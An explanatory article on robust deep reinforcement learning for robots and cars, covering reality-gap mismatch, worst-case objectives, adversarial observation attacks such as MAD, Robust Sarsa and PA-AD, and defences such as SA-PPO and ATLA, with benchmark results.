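# Robust deep reinforcement learning for robot manipulation and driving: adversarial perturbations and model mismatch

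## What can change between training and use, and what robustness means

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control a robot by trial and error. The network outputs actions, a programmed reward function scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Most of this training takes place in a simulator. The trained controller then has to run on a real machine, with noisier sensors and slower motor responses than in simulation, in surroundings the simulator only approximated. Robust reinforcement learning aims to keep performance acceptable under such changes.

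Some definitions of robustness cover only errors in the model of the environment. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collects several of these, then proposes a broader one that covers uncertainty in all the information the controller receives. The broader definition suits robots better because a false sensor reading can make an arm drop a part, just as a wrong friction coefficient can.

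### How a robot learns a policy

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At time step $t$ the robot and its surroundings are in a state $s_t$, for example the angles of all joints and the position of a part on the table. The robot takes an action $a_t$, such as a target velocity for each joint. The world then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the robot collects a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which the designer might set higher the closer the part is to its slot. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

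$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy $\pi$ is the trained function that selects the action, and $J(\pi, P)$ is the return that it earns on average under dynamics $P$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest $J(\pi, P_0)$, where $P_0$ stands for the nominal dynamics, those of the training simulator. A real robot has no direct access to the state. Its policy works from an observation, such as a camera image or a set of joint readings, and the observation can be wrong.

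Policy-gradient methods improve the network by running the current policy and estimating, for each action it took, how much better things went than they usually go from that state. This estimate is the advantage $\hat{A}_t$. With $N$ recorded steps in a batch, the network's parameters $\theta$ then move in the direction of the average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

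which raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers that of the others. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), takes several such steps on each batch of experience and removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its old value. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy and rewards some randomness in the choice of actions alongside the return. Every robust method that learns by continued interaction in *RobustRLlib*, a software library by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), can run on top of one of these two.

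Such methods need a great deal of experience. Schulman and colleagues trained each simulated robot for one million time steps per run. A real arm taking 20 actions a second would need about 14 hours of uninterrupted motion to match one run. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), collecting data on real machines is difficult because the hardware is expensive, people have to attend to it, and much of the work is hard to automate. A modern simulator runs thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time, and simulated collisions don't damage hardware.

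Training in simulation introduces a reality gap, the difference between the simulated and the real environment. A policy can score well in simulation because of a simulator error, such as a spurious contact force that holds a grasp in place. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this gap from the performance gap, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, which measures how much a policy's return changes when it moves to the real machine. They consider a perfect simulator neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy that tolerates the remaining differences can still transfer. Robust training aims to make policies more tolerant of these differences.

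### Where a change can enter

In each control step, sensors produce an observation, the policy turns it into a command, motors execute the command, and physics then determines the next state. Chen and colleagues classify changes by where they enter this loop. They also include changes to the reward, but Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) leave these out of their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, because the reward function is not used after training.

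**Observations.** An observation error changes the policy's input but not the world itself. Depth cameras are a common source of such errors on manipulators. Their readings become less certain with distance, and data go missing where depth changes abruptly, including at the edges of the object to be grasped. A car's lidar returns depend on the surface material and the angle at which the beam strikes it, and simulators reproduce these effects poorly. Observation errors do harm only by changing the policy's decisions. Schott and colleagues note that if a false reading doesn't change the chosen action, the rest of the episode is unchanged too. The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) formally models this case with an adversary that falsifies the observation but does not change the true state.

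**Actions.** Low-level controllers, hidden filters and power electronics can alter the policy's command before it reaches the joint or wheel. The limited resolution of a motor driver creates a dead zone around zero, so an arm may fail to make the last small correction of an insertion. In a driving example from Schott and colleagues, the policy commands a steering angle $\alpha$ and the vehicle receives $\alpha + \epsilon$. Altered commands can also represent physical events. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) relates them to abrupt forces on a robot.

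When the **dynamics** change, the same state and executed action lead to a different next state. Real materials deform under pressure, and real contacts alternate between sticking and sliding. Simulators replace these effects with point contacts and simplified friction, so an object may slip out of a grasp that held in simulation. For a car, the dynamics include other road users. For example, neighbouring vehicles may speed up when the policy begins a lane change, creating a traffic situation that the training simulator would not have produced. An altered action is formally a special case of changed dynamics, since it also leads to an unexpected next state. It covers only some of the possible changes, however, because distorting an arm's commands cannot reproduce every effect of a slippery table.

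**Timing.** *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), an earlier benchmark, treats delay as one cause of observation error. Chen and colleagues give it its own category, with separate settings for late sensing, late execution and an irregular control period. A separate category seems better for robots, because a late reading may accurately describe an earlier moment. A large vision-based manipulation policy can take so long to compute that the arm executes a command suited to the gripper's earlier position. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres during a camera delay of a tenth of a second.

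**Appearance and layout.** Lighting, blur, camera position and clutter mainly affect the images. Moving an object or the goal can also change the physics of the task. In manipulation, according to *Physical AI* (2026), failures are typically concentrated on unseen objects, layouts or starting positions. The standard driving example is a road sign with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes an image classifier misread the sign.

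These categories matter because they call for different remedies, and one symptom can have several causes. An arm may overshoot because its simulator has the wrong mass or because its control loop has a delay. *Physical AI* recommends replaying identical command sequences in simulation and on the hardware. If the responses differ, the dynamics model is at fault, and training on more varied images will not help. The diagnosis is urgent because a small error takes the robot slightly outside its training experience, where its next decision is less reliable, so errors can build up over the episode.

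### Random error, attack and mismatch

Changes between training and use also differ in cause. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) distinguishes the reality gap, accidents during deployment, and deliberate deception, each of which involves a different assumption about how errors behave.

Random error varies from one step to the next. Many simulators model it as Gaussian noise of fixed size, but Aljalbout and colleagues describe real sensor noise as correlated over time and dependent on motion, temperature and surface properties. A policy that learned to average out independent errors may fail when ten consecutive readings are off in the same direction.

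Model mismatch persists during use. If the simulator's friction coefficient is 0.6 and the real table's is 0.4, the same discrepancy affects every grasp, and averaging over many grasps does not remove it. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, this discrepancy is not chosen to cause harm, and it may be harmless.

An attacker chooses the change because it does harm. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, review spoofed and jammed sensors as well as physical marks that make a vision system misread a stop sign. Two assumptions fix how strong such an attacker is. The first is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed at one step. For an observation $o$ and its falsified version $o'$ the usual condition is

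$$\|o' - o\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

With the maximum norm ($p = \infty$) and $\epsilon = 0.01$ radian, every joint reading may simultaneously be wrong by up to 0.01 radian. A budget is therefore meaningful only with its norm and units. The same numerical value of $\epsilon$ could be negligible for a joint angle in degrees but large for a position in metres.

The second assumption is how much the attacker knows about the policy. A white-box attacker has full access to the policy's parameters, and so can compute how each reading influences the output and shift every reading in the most damaging direction. A black-box attacker has to learn from the policy's behaviour. Of the 29 attacks on visual perception that Li and colleagues tabulate, 20 are white-box. Few outsiders would have such access to a commercial robot, so white-box results are better evidence of how badly a policy could fail than of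 how often it will. Schott and colleagues defend the white-box setting on those grounds, as an idealized but thorough stress test.

### The average case and the worst case

Suppose that the designer accepts that the real dynamics will differ from $P_0$. There are two natural ways to rewrite the training objective:

$$\text{average case:}\quad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim D}\left[J(\pi, P)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case:}\quad \max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P)$$

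The average-case objective scores a policy by its expected return over a probability distribution $D$ of conditions that the robot may meet. Domain randomization, which trains across many randomly varied simulators, optimizes this objective. The worst-case, or max-min, objective scores a policy by its lowest return over an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which is a list or range of conditions without probabilities. An MDP with this objective is called a robust MDP. Both objectives also apply to false observations or altered commands, where the perturbation budget defines the uncertainty set.

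The two can disagree about which policy is better. Take two invented grasping policies and three levels of friction between gripper and object:

| | High friction | Medium friction | Low friction | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 95 | 45 | 80 | 45 |
| Policy B | 78 | 76 | 71 | 75 | 71 |

A has the higher average, 80 to 75, but B has the higher worst case, 71 to 45. If high friction is the nominal condition, choosing B lowers the nominal score by 22 points and raises the score on slippery objects by 26.

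Both verdicts depend on a choice made before training. The average of 80 assumes that the three levels are equally common. If low friction accounted for more than about 44% of use, with the rest split evenly between the other two levels, B would win on the average as well. The worst-case verdict depends only on what the set contains, not on how often each condition occurs. Without the low-friction level, A would win by 95 to 76. If the set included an oily object that neither policy could hold, both might score near zero, and the worst case would no longer separate them. The physical meaning of a return of 45 also matters. If it means slower work, the average is a sensible guide, but if it means a part thrown across the room, most operators would prefer B.

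### Why train against an adversary when nobody attacks

Robust training often uses an adversary to find the minimum in the max-min objective. The adversary is a search procedure or a second trained policy that chooses perturbations to lower the robot's return. The idea comes from control engineering and originally had little to do with attackers. In H-infinity control, engineers design a controller so that disturbances of any form have a bounded effect on its error. Morimoto and Doya applied this principle to reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published first as a conference paper and then as the 2005 journal article that later work usually cites.

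They start from the observation that a wrong model makes the real state drift away from the predicted one. The designer can treat this drift as if an outside force had caused it. Modelling errors can be strongly correlated, so Gaussian noise is a poor stand-in for that force. Morimoto and Doya therefore train two components together: an actor that chooses the control input and a disturber that chooses a disturbance $w$. The actor maximizes, and the disturber minimizes, the accumulated value of

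$$q = r + c^2 w^2,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $c$ sets the price of disturbance. A large push raises $q$ and so costs the disturber something, which makes it worthwhile only where it does enough damage. Later methods often replace this price with a hard budget. The price has a lower limit too: if $c$ is too small, the disturbance becomes so cheap that no suitable policy exists.

Morimoto and Doya's nonlinear test used a simulated pendulum that the controller had to swing upright. Both a standard and a robust controller learned the task with a mass of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When the mass was raised to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient to 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded and the standard one failed, although the standard controller had needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. One altered pendulum in simulation is weak evidence, but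 it shows a practical reason to train against an adversary even when nobody attacks the system. The training prepared the controller for a mass and friction that it had not been trained on.

Adding random disturbances and training for longer may not be enough, because harmful combinations can be rare. If a robot has 20 sensor readings, each wrong by the full budget, upward or downward at random, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of signs. A single damaging combination would turn up about once in a million steps, whereas an adversary can search for it directly. The designer also seldom knows how often each condition will occur in use, and the max-min objective does not require these frequencies.

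The drawback is excessive caution. Schott and colleagues warn that an uncertainty set without reasonable limits fills training with highly unrealistic scenarios, and that in the extreme the policy chooses every action with equal probability because nothing it could learn helps in all of them. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, write that training on the nominal model alone gives fragile policies, that training for every possible model gives overly pessimistic ones, and that adversarial training is often unstable. The choice of uncertainty set therefore matters a great deal, and measurements are a better basis for it than convenience. If tests on the actual parts put friction between 0.3 and 0.6, a set that reaches down to 0.05 makes the robot sacrifice performance to prepare for conditions it will probably never meet, while a set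 that stops at 0.5 omits some conditions it will meet.

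## The worst possible sensor error, and how it is found

A car that plans its route from a GPS fix can hit a wall when the fix is a few metres off. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* to introduce the SA-MDP, a model in which an adversary falsifies what the policy observes. Researchers can use the model to define the worst case precisely, as the lowest return a given policy can get when every reading may be wrong by up to a set amount. A short program can compute this return exactly for a problem with a handful of states. For a neural network that controls a robot, researchers can only search for damaging errors, and the result depends heavily on how well they search.

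### The strongest adversary against a fixed policy

An SA-MDP adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing the states the adversary may report in place of $s$. The adversary is a function $\nu$ with $\nu(s) \in B(s)$. The policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, while the reward and the next state still depend on the true $s$. In robot experiments, $B(s)$ usually contains every vector of readings within the budget $\epsilon$ of the true one in the maximum norm. The standard model for noisy sensors, the partially observable MDP, gives each sensor error a fixed probability, so it cannot represent an adversary that picks the error most harmful to a particular policy.

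Hold the policy fixed and let $\tilde V(s)$ be the return that it collects from state $s$ under the strongest adversary. This value satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s')\Big].$$

The false state $\hat s$ is an input only to the policy, so the adversary can trigger only actions that the policy would take at some state in $B(s)$.

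To solve the equation, a program starts with $\tilde V = 0$ everywhere, computes the right-hand side for every state, puts the results back in, and repeats. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for one such sweep and apply it to two different guesses $V_1$ and $V_2$. For any one false reading the rewards are the same in both cases and cancel. What remains is $\gamma$ times an average of the differences between $V_1$ and $V_2$, which is at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference. Taking the minimum over readings cannot widen the gap, because the minima of two functions never lie further apart than the functions do at their point of greatest difference. Hence

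$$\|\mathcal{L}V_1 - \mathcal{L}V_2\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|V_1 - V_2\|_\infty .$$

An operator with this property is a contraction, so repeated sweeps converge to the same solution from any starting guess. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 within 459 sweeps.

The calculation works because, when the robot's policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. The state is the robot's true state, the action is the false reading, and the reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. By standard MDP theory, a strongest adversary exists and gains nothing from choosing its actions at random.

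### Three states and no best policy

Finding the best policy against such an adversary is much harder, as a three-state example in the appendix of the 2020 paper shows. In state S1, action A2 earns 1 and leads to S2, while A1 earns nothing and stays put. In S2 and S3, A1 earns 1 and stays put, while A2 earns nothing and moves on, from S2 to S3 or from S3 back to S1. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state as any other. (The appendix's printed list of transitions contains a slip, but these rules reproduce its values.) The worst-case returns are:

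| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 in S1, A1 in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always A2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| A1 or A2 by coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an adversary, the policy in the top row is the best. It earns 1 at every step, which adds up to 100 from any start. The adversary makes it take the unrewarded action every time by reporting S1 as S2, and both S2 and S3 as S1. The same method defeats six of the eight deterministic policies, those that use both actions. Each of the other two always takes the same action, so false readings don't affect it. The coin flip also ignores its observation, and it earns half a point per step on average from any start.

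Zhang and colleagues draw two theorems from this example. In an ordinary MDP, for any randomized policy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state. This is not always true in an SA-MDP, since no deterministic policy in the example matches the coin flip from all three states. This is a limited result, because always taking A1 earns twice as much as the coin flip from S2 and S3. If the three starting states were equally likely, always taking A1 would also earn more on average, 66.7 against 50. The coin flip beats every deterministic policy only when episodes start in S1, where it earns 50 and the best deterministic policy earns 33.7.

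The other theorem concerns stationary Markov policies, which react only to the current observation and in the same way at every step. An ordinary MDP always has one that is best from every state, but an SA-MDP may not. In the example, a policy that was best from every state would have to earn the full 100 from S2 and S3, so it would always have to take A1 there. If it ever took A2 in S1, the adversary could report S2 and S3 as S1 and lower the return from both. It would therefore have to take A1 in S1 too, but then it would earn 0 from S1, where the coin flip earns 50. So which of two policies is better can depend on where the robot starts, even when the designer knows the dynamics and the error budget exactly.

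The theorem does not cover policies with memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested one in a small grid world with a target and several traps, where the adversary could shift the observed position by one cell. They first computed the ordinary optimal policy exactly, without a neural network, and the strongest adversary still repeatedly drove it into a trap. A controller with eight internal memory states almost cancelled the effect, but it was computed for a known adversary and may not withstand one that adapts to it. The ordinary policy's failure shows that some of the weakness lies in the policy itself, so a smoother or better-trained network would not remove all of it.

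### From one gradient step to a trained adversary

The exact calculation needs a table with a row for every state. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in the standard benchmarks, has 111 readings, so even with only ten levels for each reading, its table would need $10^{111}$ rows. Researchers therefore search for harmful readings instead. A successful attack proves that the policy can fail that badly, but the return it reaches is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. If an attack fails, the search may simply have been poor.

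The simplest search takes a single gradient step. Huang and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, describe its aim as making the policy's preferred action $a^*$ as improbable as possible. The gradient gives the direction in which each reading should move, and the attack moves every reading by the whole budget:

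$$\hat s = s - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s\, \pi(a^* \mid s)\big).$$

In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Sun and colleagues found that an attack with this aim cut one policy's score from 21 to −10. It changed each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and random noise of the same size did no damage. However, the method pushes the policy away from its best action without regard to how bad the replacement is. It also needs a list of discrete actions, whereas a robot's motor commands vary continuously.

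Critic-guided attacks do take account of the replacement. A critic is a network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return after action $a$ in state $s$. Starting from the true reading $s^0 = s$, the attack takes several small steps towards readings that trigger low-value actions, and after each step it projects the result back into the allowed set:

$$s^{k+1} = \operatorname{Proj}_{B(s)}\Big[s^k - \eta\,\nabla_{s^k} Q\big(s^0, \pi(s^k)\big)\Big],$$

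where $\eta$ is the step size. The critic has to judge the action in the true state $s^0$, because that is where the robot will execute it. An earlier version by Pattanaik and colleagues (2018) used the false state in both places, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful. The attack is only as good as its critic. PPO makes matters worse, since it learns only the value of states, $V(s)$, and not the value of actions. An attacker who minimizes $V(\hat s)$ finds a reading that would be bad news if it were true, which need not be a reading that causes a bad action.

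The maximal action difference (MAD) attack does without a critic. It looks for the reading that changes the policy's output the most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise with fixed covariance $\Sigma$ to a mean command $\mu(s)$, this amounts to

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big).$$

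The gradient of this expression is zero at the true reading, so plain gradient ascent starting there would never move. The attack adds random noise to its steps to get away from that point. It can still settle on a sensor error that changes the action a lot but does little harm.

Robust Sarsa, also from the 2020 paper, supplies the action-value critic that PPO lacks. The attacker runs the finished policy and fits an action-value network to the recorded rewards with Sarsa, a standard learning rule. A penalty keeps the network's estimate from jumping when the action changes slightly, because such jumps would give the attacker useless directions. The attacker then uses the network in the critic-guided steps above.

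All of these methods choose each false reading separately. The 2021 paper goes back to the observation that the adversary has an MDP of its own, and solves that MDP with ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. The adversary's network receives the true state and outputs a change $\Delta$ to the readings.
2. The attack clips $s + \Delta$ to the allowed set and passes it to the policy.
3. The policy acts, and the adversary receives the robot's reward with the sign reversed.
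4. PPO updates the adversary's network, while the policy stays fixed.

Such an adversary can do less damage now in order to do more later. It doesn't need the policy's parameters, but it does need the true states, the rewards and a great many trial runs. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network may miss the strongest attack. They trained roughly 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each policy and reported the most damaging one.

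Learning a change to every reading becomes hard when there are many readings. The Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD) of Sun and colleagues shrinks the problem by learning over actions instead of readings. One component, the director, learns by reinforcement learning which action $\hat a$ would hurt most in the long run. The other, the actor, uses the policy's parameters to find the allowed reading that brings the policy closest to that action:

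$$\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \|\pi(\hat s) - \hat a\|.$$

For Ant, the director chooses eight motor commands instead of changes to 111 sensor readings. The reduction is far larger with camera images. In the video game RoadRunner, the 2021 adversary barely lowered a score of about 46,000, while PA-AD reduced it to zero with the same number of training steps. The drawback is that PA-AD is a white-box attack.

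### One policy under each attack

The 2021 papers report the same baseline returns for four PPO policies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose locomotion tasks reward legged robots for moving forward, so the attacks can be compared. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes. The attack budgets, on normalized sensor readings, are 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper, 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

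| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3167 | 4472 | 7117 | 5687 |
| Random noise | 2101 | 3007 | 5486 | 5261 |
| Critic-guided | 1464 | 3424 | 5761 | 4934 |
| Maximal action difference | 1410 | 2869 | 1836 | 1759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned adversary (2021) | 636 | 1086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2580 |

Testing the Ant policy only with random noise and the critic-guided attack would show a loss of at most 13% of its return. Robust Sarsa reduces the return by 95% and nearly stops the robot. The learned adversary makes the robot walk in the wrong direction, which the reward function penalizes. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the critic-guided attack does less damage than random noise, probably because PPO's critic does not estimate the value of individual actions. PA-AD is the strongest attack on three of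 the four robots, but it is weaker than the 2021 adversary on HalfCheetah, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that it universally outperforms earlier methods.

An attacker without the policy's parameters can still do considerable harm. In the Snooping attack, which the 2021 paper also tested, the attacker trains an imitation of the policy on its recorded behaviour, computes false sensor readings that mislead the imitation, and feeds them to the original policy. The HalfCheetah policy's score fell to 1637, slightly lower than under the white-box MAD attack, though the Ant policy still scored 3668.

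### How weak tests flatter a defence

The same pattern makes defences look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues tested a Hopper policy trained under critic-guided attacks, following Pattanaik and colleagues. Its reward was 2755 without an attack and 2681 under the attack used in training, a loss of 3%. The reward fell to 1395 under MAD, 1219 under Robust Sarsa, and 291 under the learned adversary. The undefended policy in the table scored 636 against a learned adversary, so the defence reduced the reward under the strongest attack available.

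A few months later, a better defence also failed against a stronger attack. SA-PPO, from the 2020 paper, adds a penalty to PPO's training for large changes of action under false readings. An Ant policy trained this way scored 4292 without an attack and 2511 against the 2021 adversary. With the same budget, PA-AD made the robot walk backwards and cut its score to −1296. The undefended policy fell to −2580 under PA-AD, so the penalty helped, but it did not make the policy robust.

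PA-AD does not reliably find the worst error either. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained 2,328 attackers against each of 24 defended policies: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with the 2021 method and 432 with Robust Sarsa. Earlier evaluations had used 30, 50 or 216. Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return for 13 of the policies, the 2021 method for eight and PA-AD for only three, even though they had already discarded candidate policies that did badly against a preliminary set of 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. Many of the margins are small, but some are large. For example, one Walker2d policy kept a return of 2667 under Robust Sarsa and 1603 under PA-AD. The ranking in the table above therefore holds for undefended policies but not reliably for defended ones, so a credible test needs several families of attack.

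It also takes a lot of computing. Andam and colleagues needed about 1,382 processor-hours per policy to run the full set of attackers, or 58 days on a single processor, whereas training a policy took two to three hours of elapsed time. The search made at least one defence look weaker than it had before. A Walker2d policy trained with the 2020 penalty earned a reward of 6129 when unattacked and 401 under its worst attacker. In the 2021 paper, a different policy with the same kind of penalty still earned 2908 under the strongest attack tried.

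More recent attacks relax some of the assumptions. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists a 2024 method that weakens robust policies further by exploiting correlations over time, which real sensor errors also show. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) presents an attack on controllers trained under safety constraints that requires no access to their parameters.

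A single budget of 0.15 for every normalized reading allows the same error in a precise joint encoder as in a rough velocity estimate, so the worst case may depend on an error that the encoder would never produce. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) replaces the single budget $\epsilon$ with a separate limit $r_i(s)$ for each reading $i$, which can vary with the state, and adapts the critic-guided, MAD and PA-AD attacks to these limits. This seems the more useful test for a physical robot, provided the limits come from measurements of its sensors.

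## Training a policy to withstand false observations

A false reading does harm only through the policy's actions, so one defence is to train a policy whose actions hardly change when observations vary within the error budget. SA-PPO does this, using a method that Zhang and colleagues derived in 2020 from a bound on how much return an adversary can take away. Later methods kept the idea and added either a trained adversary or an estimate of how much harm a changed action would do.

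### A bound on the loss, and how loose it is

The bound measures a change in behaviour by the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's return from state $s$ without an attack and $\tilde V(s)$ its return under the strongest adversary. Then

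$$\max_s \big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, in absolute value.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $\alpha$ is about 19,800 $R_{\max}$. A distance of 0.01 means that a false reading shifts at most one percent of the probability from some actions to others, but the bound on the loss is then 198 $R_{\max}$. If rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than 100 $R_{\max}$, the highest possible return, so the bound is informative for such tasks only when the distance is below about 0.005.

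The square in the denominator explains most of this. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted weights of the steps in an episode add up to about 100. The adversary may cause a wrong action at any step, and the bound has to cover tasks in which one wrong action loses all later reward, worth up to another 100 steps. In most robot tasks, a single wrong action could do that much damage at only some steps, if any.

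The bound also limits only the loss in return under attack, so a policy with a small bound can still earn a low return. The coin-flip policy in the three-state example has a distance of zero and loses nothing under attack, but it earns only half of the maximum return. Training therefore has to pursue both reward and steadiness.

### The penalty in SA-PPO

Total variation distance has no convenient formula for most policies. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the inequality $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, which replaces it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a single mean command $\mu(s)$, the divergence is

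$$D_{KL} = \frac{\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose a false reading moves the mean command for a joint by 0.1, and $\sigma = 0.2$. The divergence is $0.01/0.08 = 0.125$, so the inequality gives a total variation distance of at most 0.25. The exact distance is about 0.197. With either value, the bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee. Keeping the distance to 0.005 would require a shift of at most about 0.0025. The divergence is still practical to reduce during training because it is smooth and grows with the square of the shift.

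SA-PPO adds it to PPO's objective as a penalty. With several motors and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\frac12\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big),$$

multiplied by a weight $\kappa$ that Zhang and colleagues choose between 0.003 and 1. The sum runs over the states in the recorded episodes, whereas the bound takes the maximum over all states. This makes training feasible, but it also means that the penalty doesn't cover states that the robot reaches only when someone attacks it.

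Each update has to find the worst reading $\hat s$ for every recorded state. One version of SA-PPO searches for it with noisy gradient steps and may miss it. The other uses convex relaxation to compute an upper limit on how much a false reading could change the command. The simplest form of convex relaxation, interval bound propagation, computes the range of possible values at each layer of the network in turn. If a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$ and each input may be wrong by 0.05, its output may be wrong by at most $0.05 \times (2+3) = 0.25$. Repeating this for every layer gives a range that is guaranteed to contain every command a false reading could cause. The range is often too wide, because the method treats errors in different units as independent even when they come from the same input. For example, a network that computes $x$ twice and subtracts the results always outputs zero, but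 if $x$ may be wrong by 0.05, interval arithmetic gives the output an error of up to 0.1.

In the 2020 tests, the penalty with the gradient search raised the lowest return under five attacks from 733 to 1403 on Hopper, from 914 to 2468 on Walker2d, and from 884 to 6074 on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 376 readings. The version with the guaranteed limit raised the return less, to 1224, 2076 and 4690, perhaps because the wide ranges made it suppress changes in action that no real reading could cause.

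### Why training on attacked observations went wrong

A more obvious approach is to attack the policy during training, as engineers do with image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO, attacking either half of the training steps or all of them. Without attacks, the resulting Hopper policies earned returns of 174 and 6, compared with 3168 for ordinary training. On Walker2d, both returns were negative.

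Training against attacks is easier in classification, because a picture of a stop sign keeps its correct label however the attacker alters it, and the training set stays the same. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* that reinforcement learning has no stationary training set and must also work out which earlier action earned a later reward. If a walking policy faces full-strength attacks early in training, the robot probably falls over before it has recorded much successful walking. The attacker also uses the critic to choose the direction of each perturbation. Because the critic changes with every update, the policy keeps adapting to errors that the next attack no longer produces.

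The collapse is not inevitable, however. The Hopper policy that Zhang and colleagues trained under critic-guided attacks in 2021 learned to walk, but stronger attacks still defeated it, so stable training against a weak adversary does not help much.

Later work strengthens the perturbations gradually or keeps the source of the attacks fixed. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) raises the perturbation budget from zero to its full value over the first 3,662 of 4,882 training iterations on Ant. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) takes its training attacks from a frozen source, so that the policy does not have to adapt to attacks that keep changing, and combines them with the SA-PPO penalty.

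### Alternating training and the use of memory

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from the 2021 paper, replaces the weak critic-guided attack with the learned adversary from the same paper. Both networks start untrained, and each round has three steps:

1. The adversary stays fixed. The policy runs in the simulator and receives the falsified readings.
2. PPO updates the policy on the recorded readings, actions and rewards.
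3. The policy stays fixed, and PPO updates the adversary.

In step 2, the policy and its critic learn from the false readings. The simulator could supply the true states, but giving them to the policy and critic led to worse results. The true states would also be unavailable when the robot is in use.

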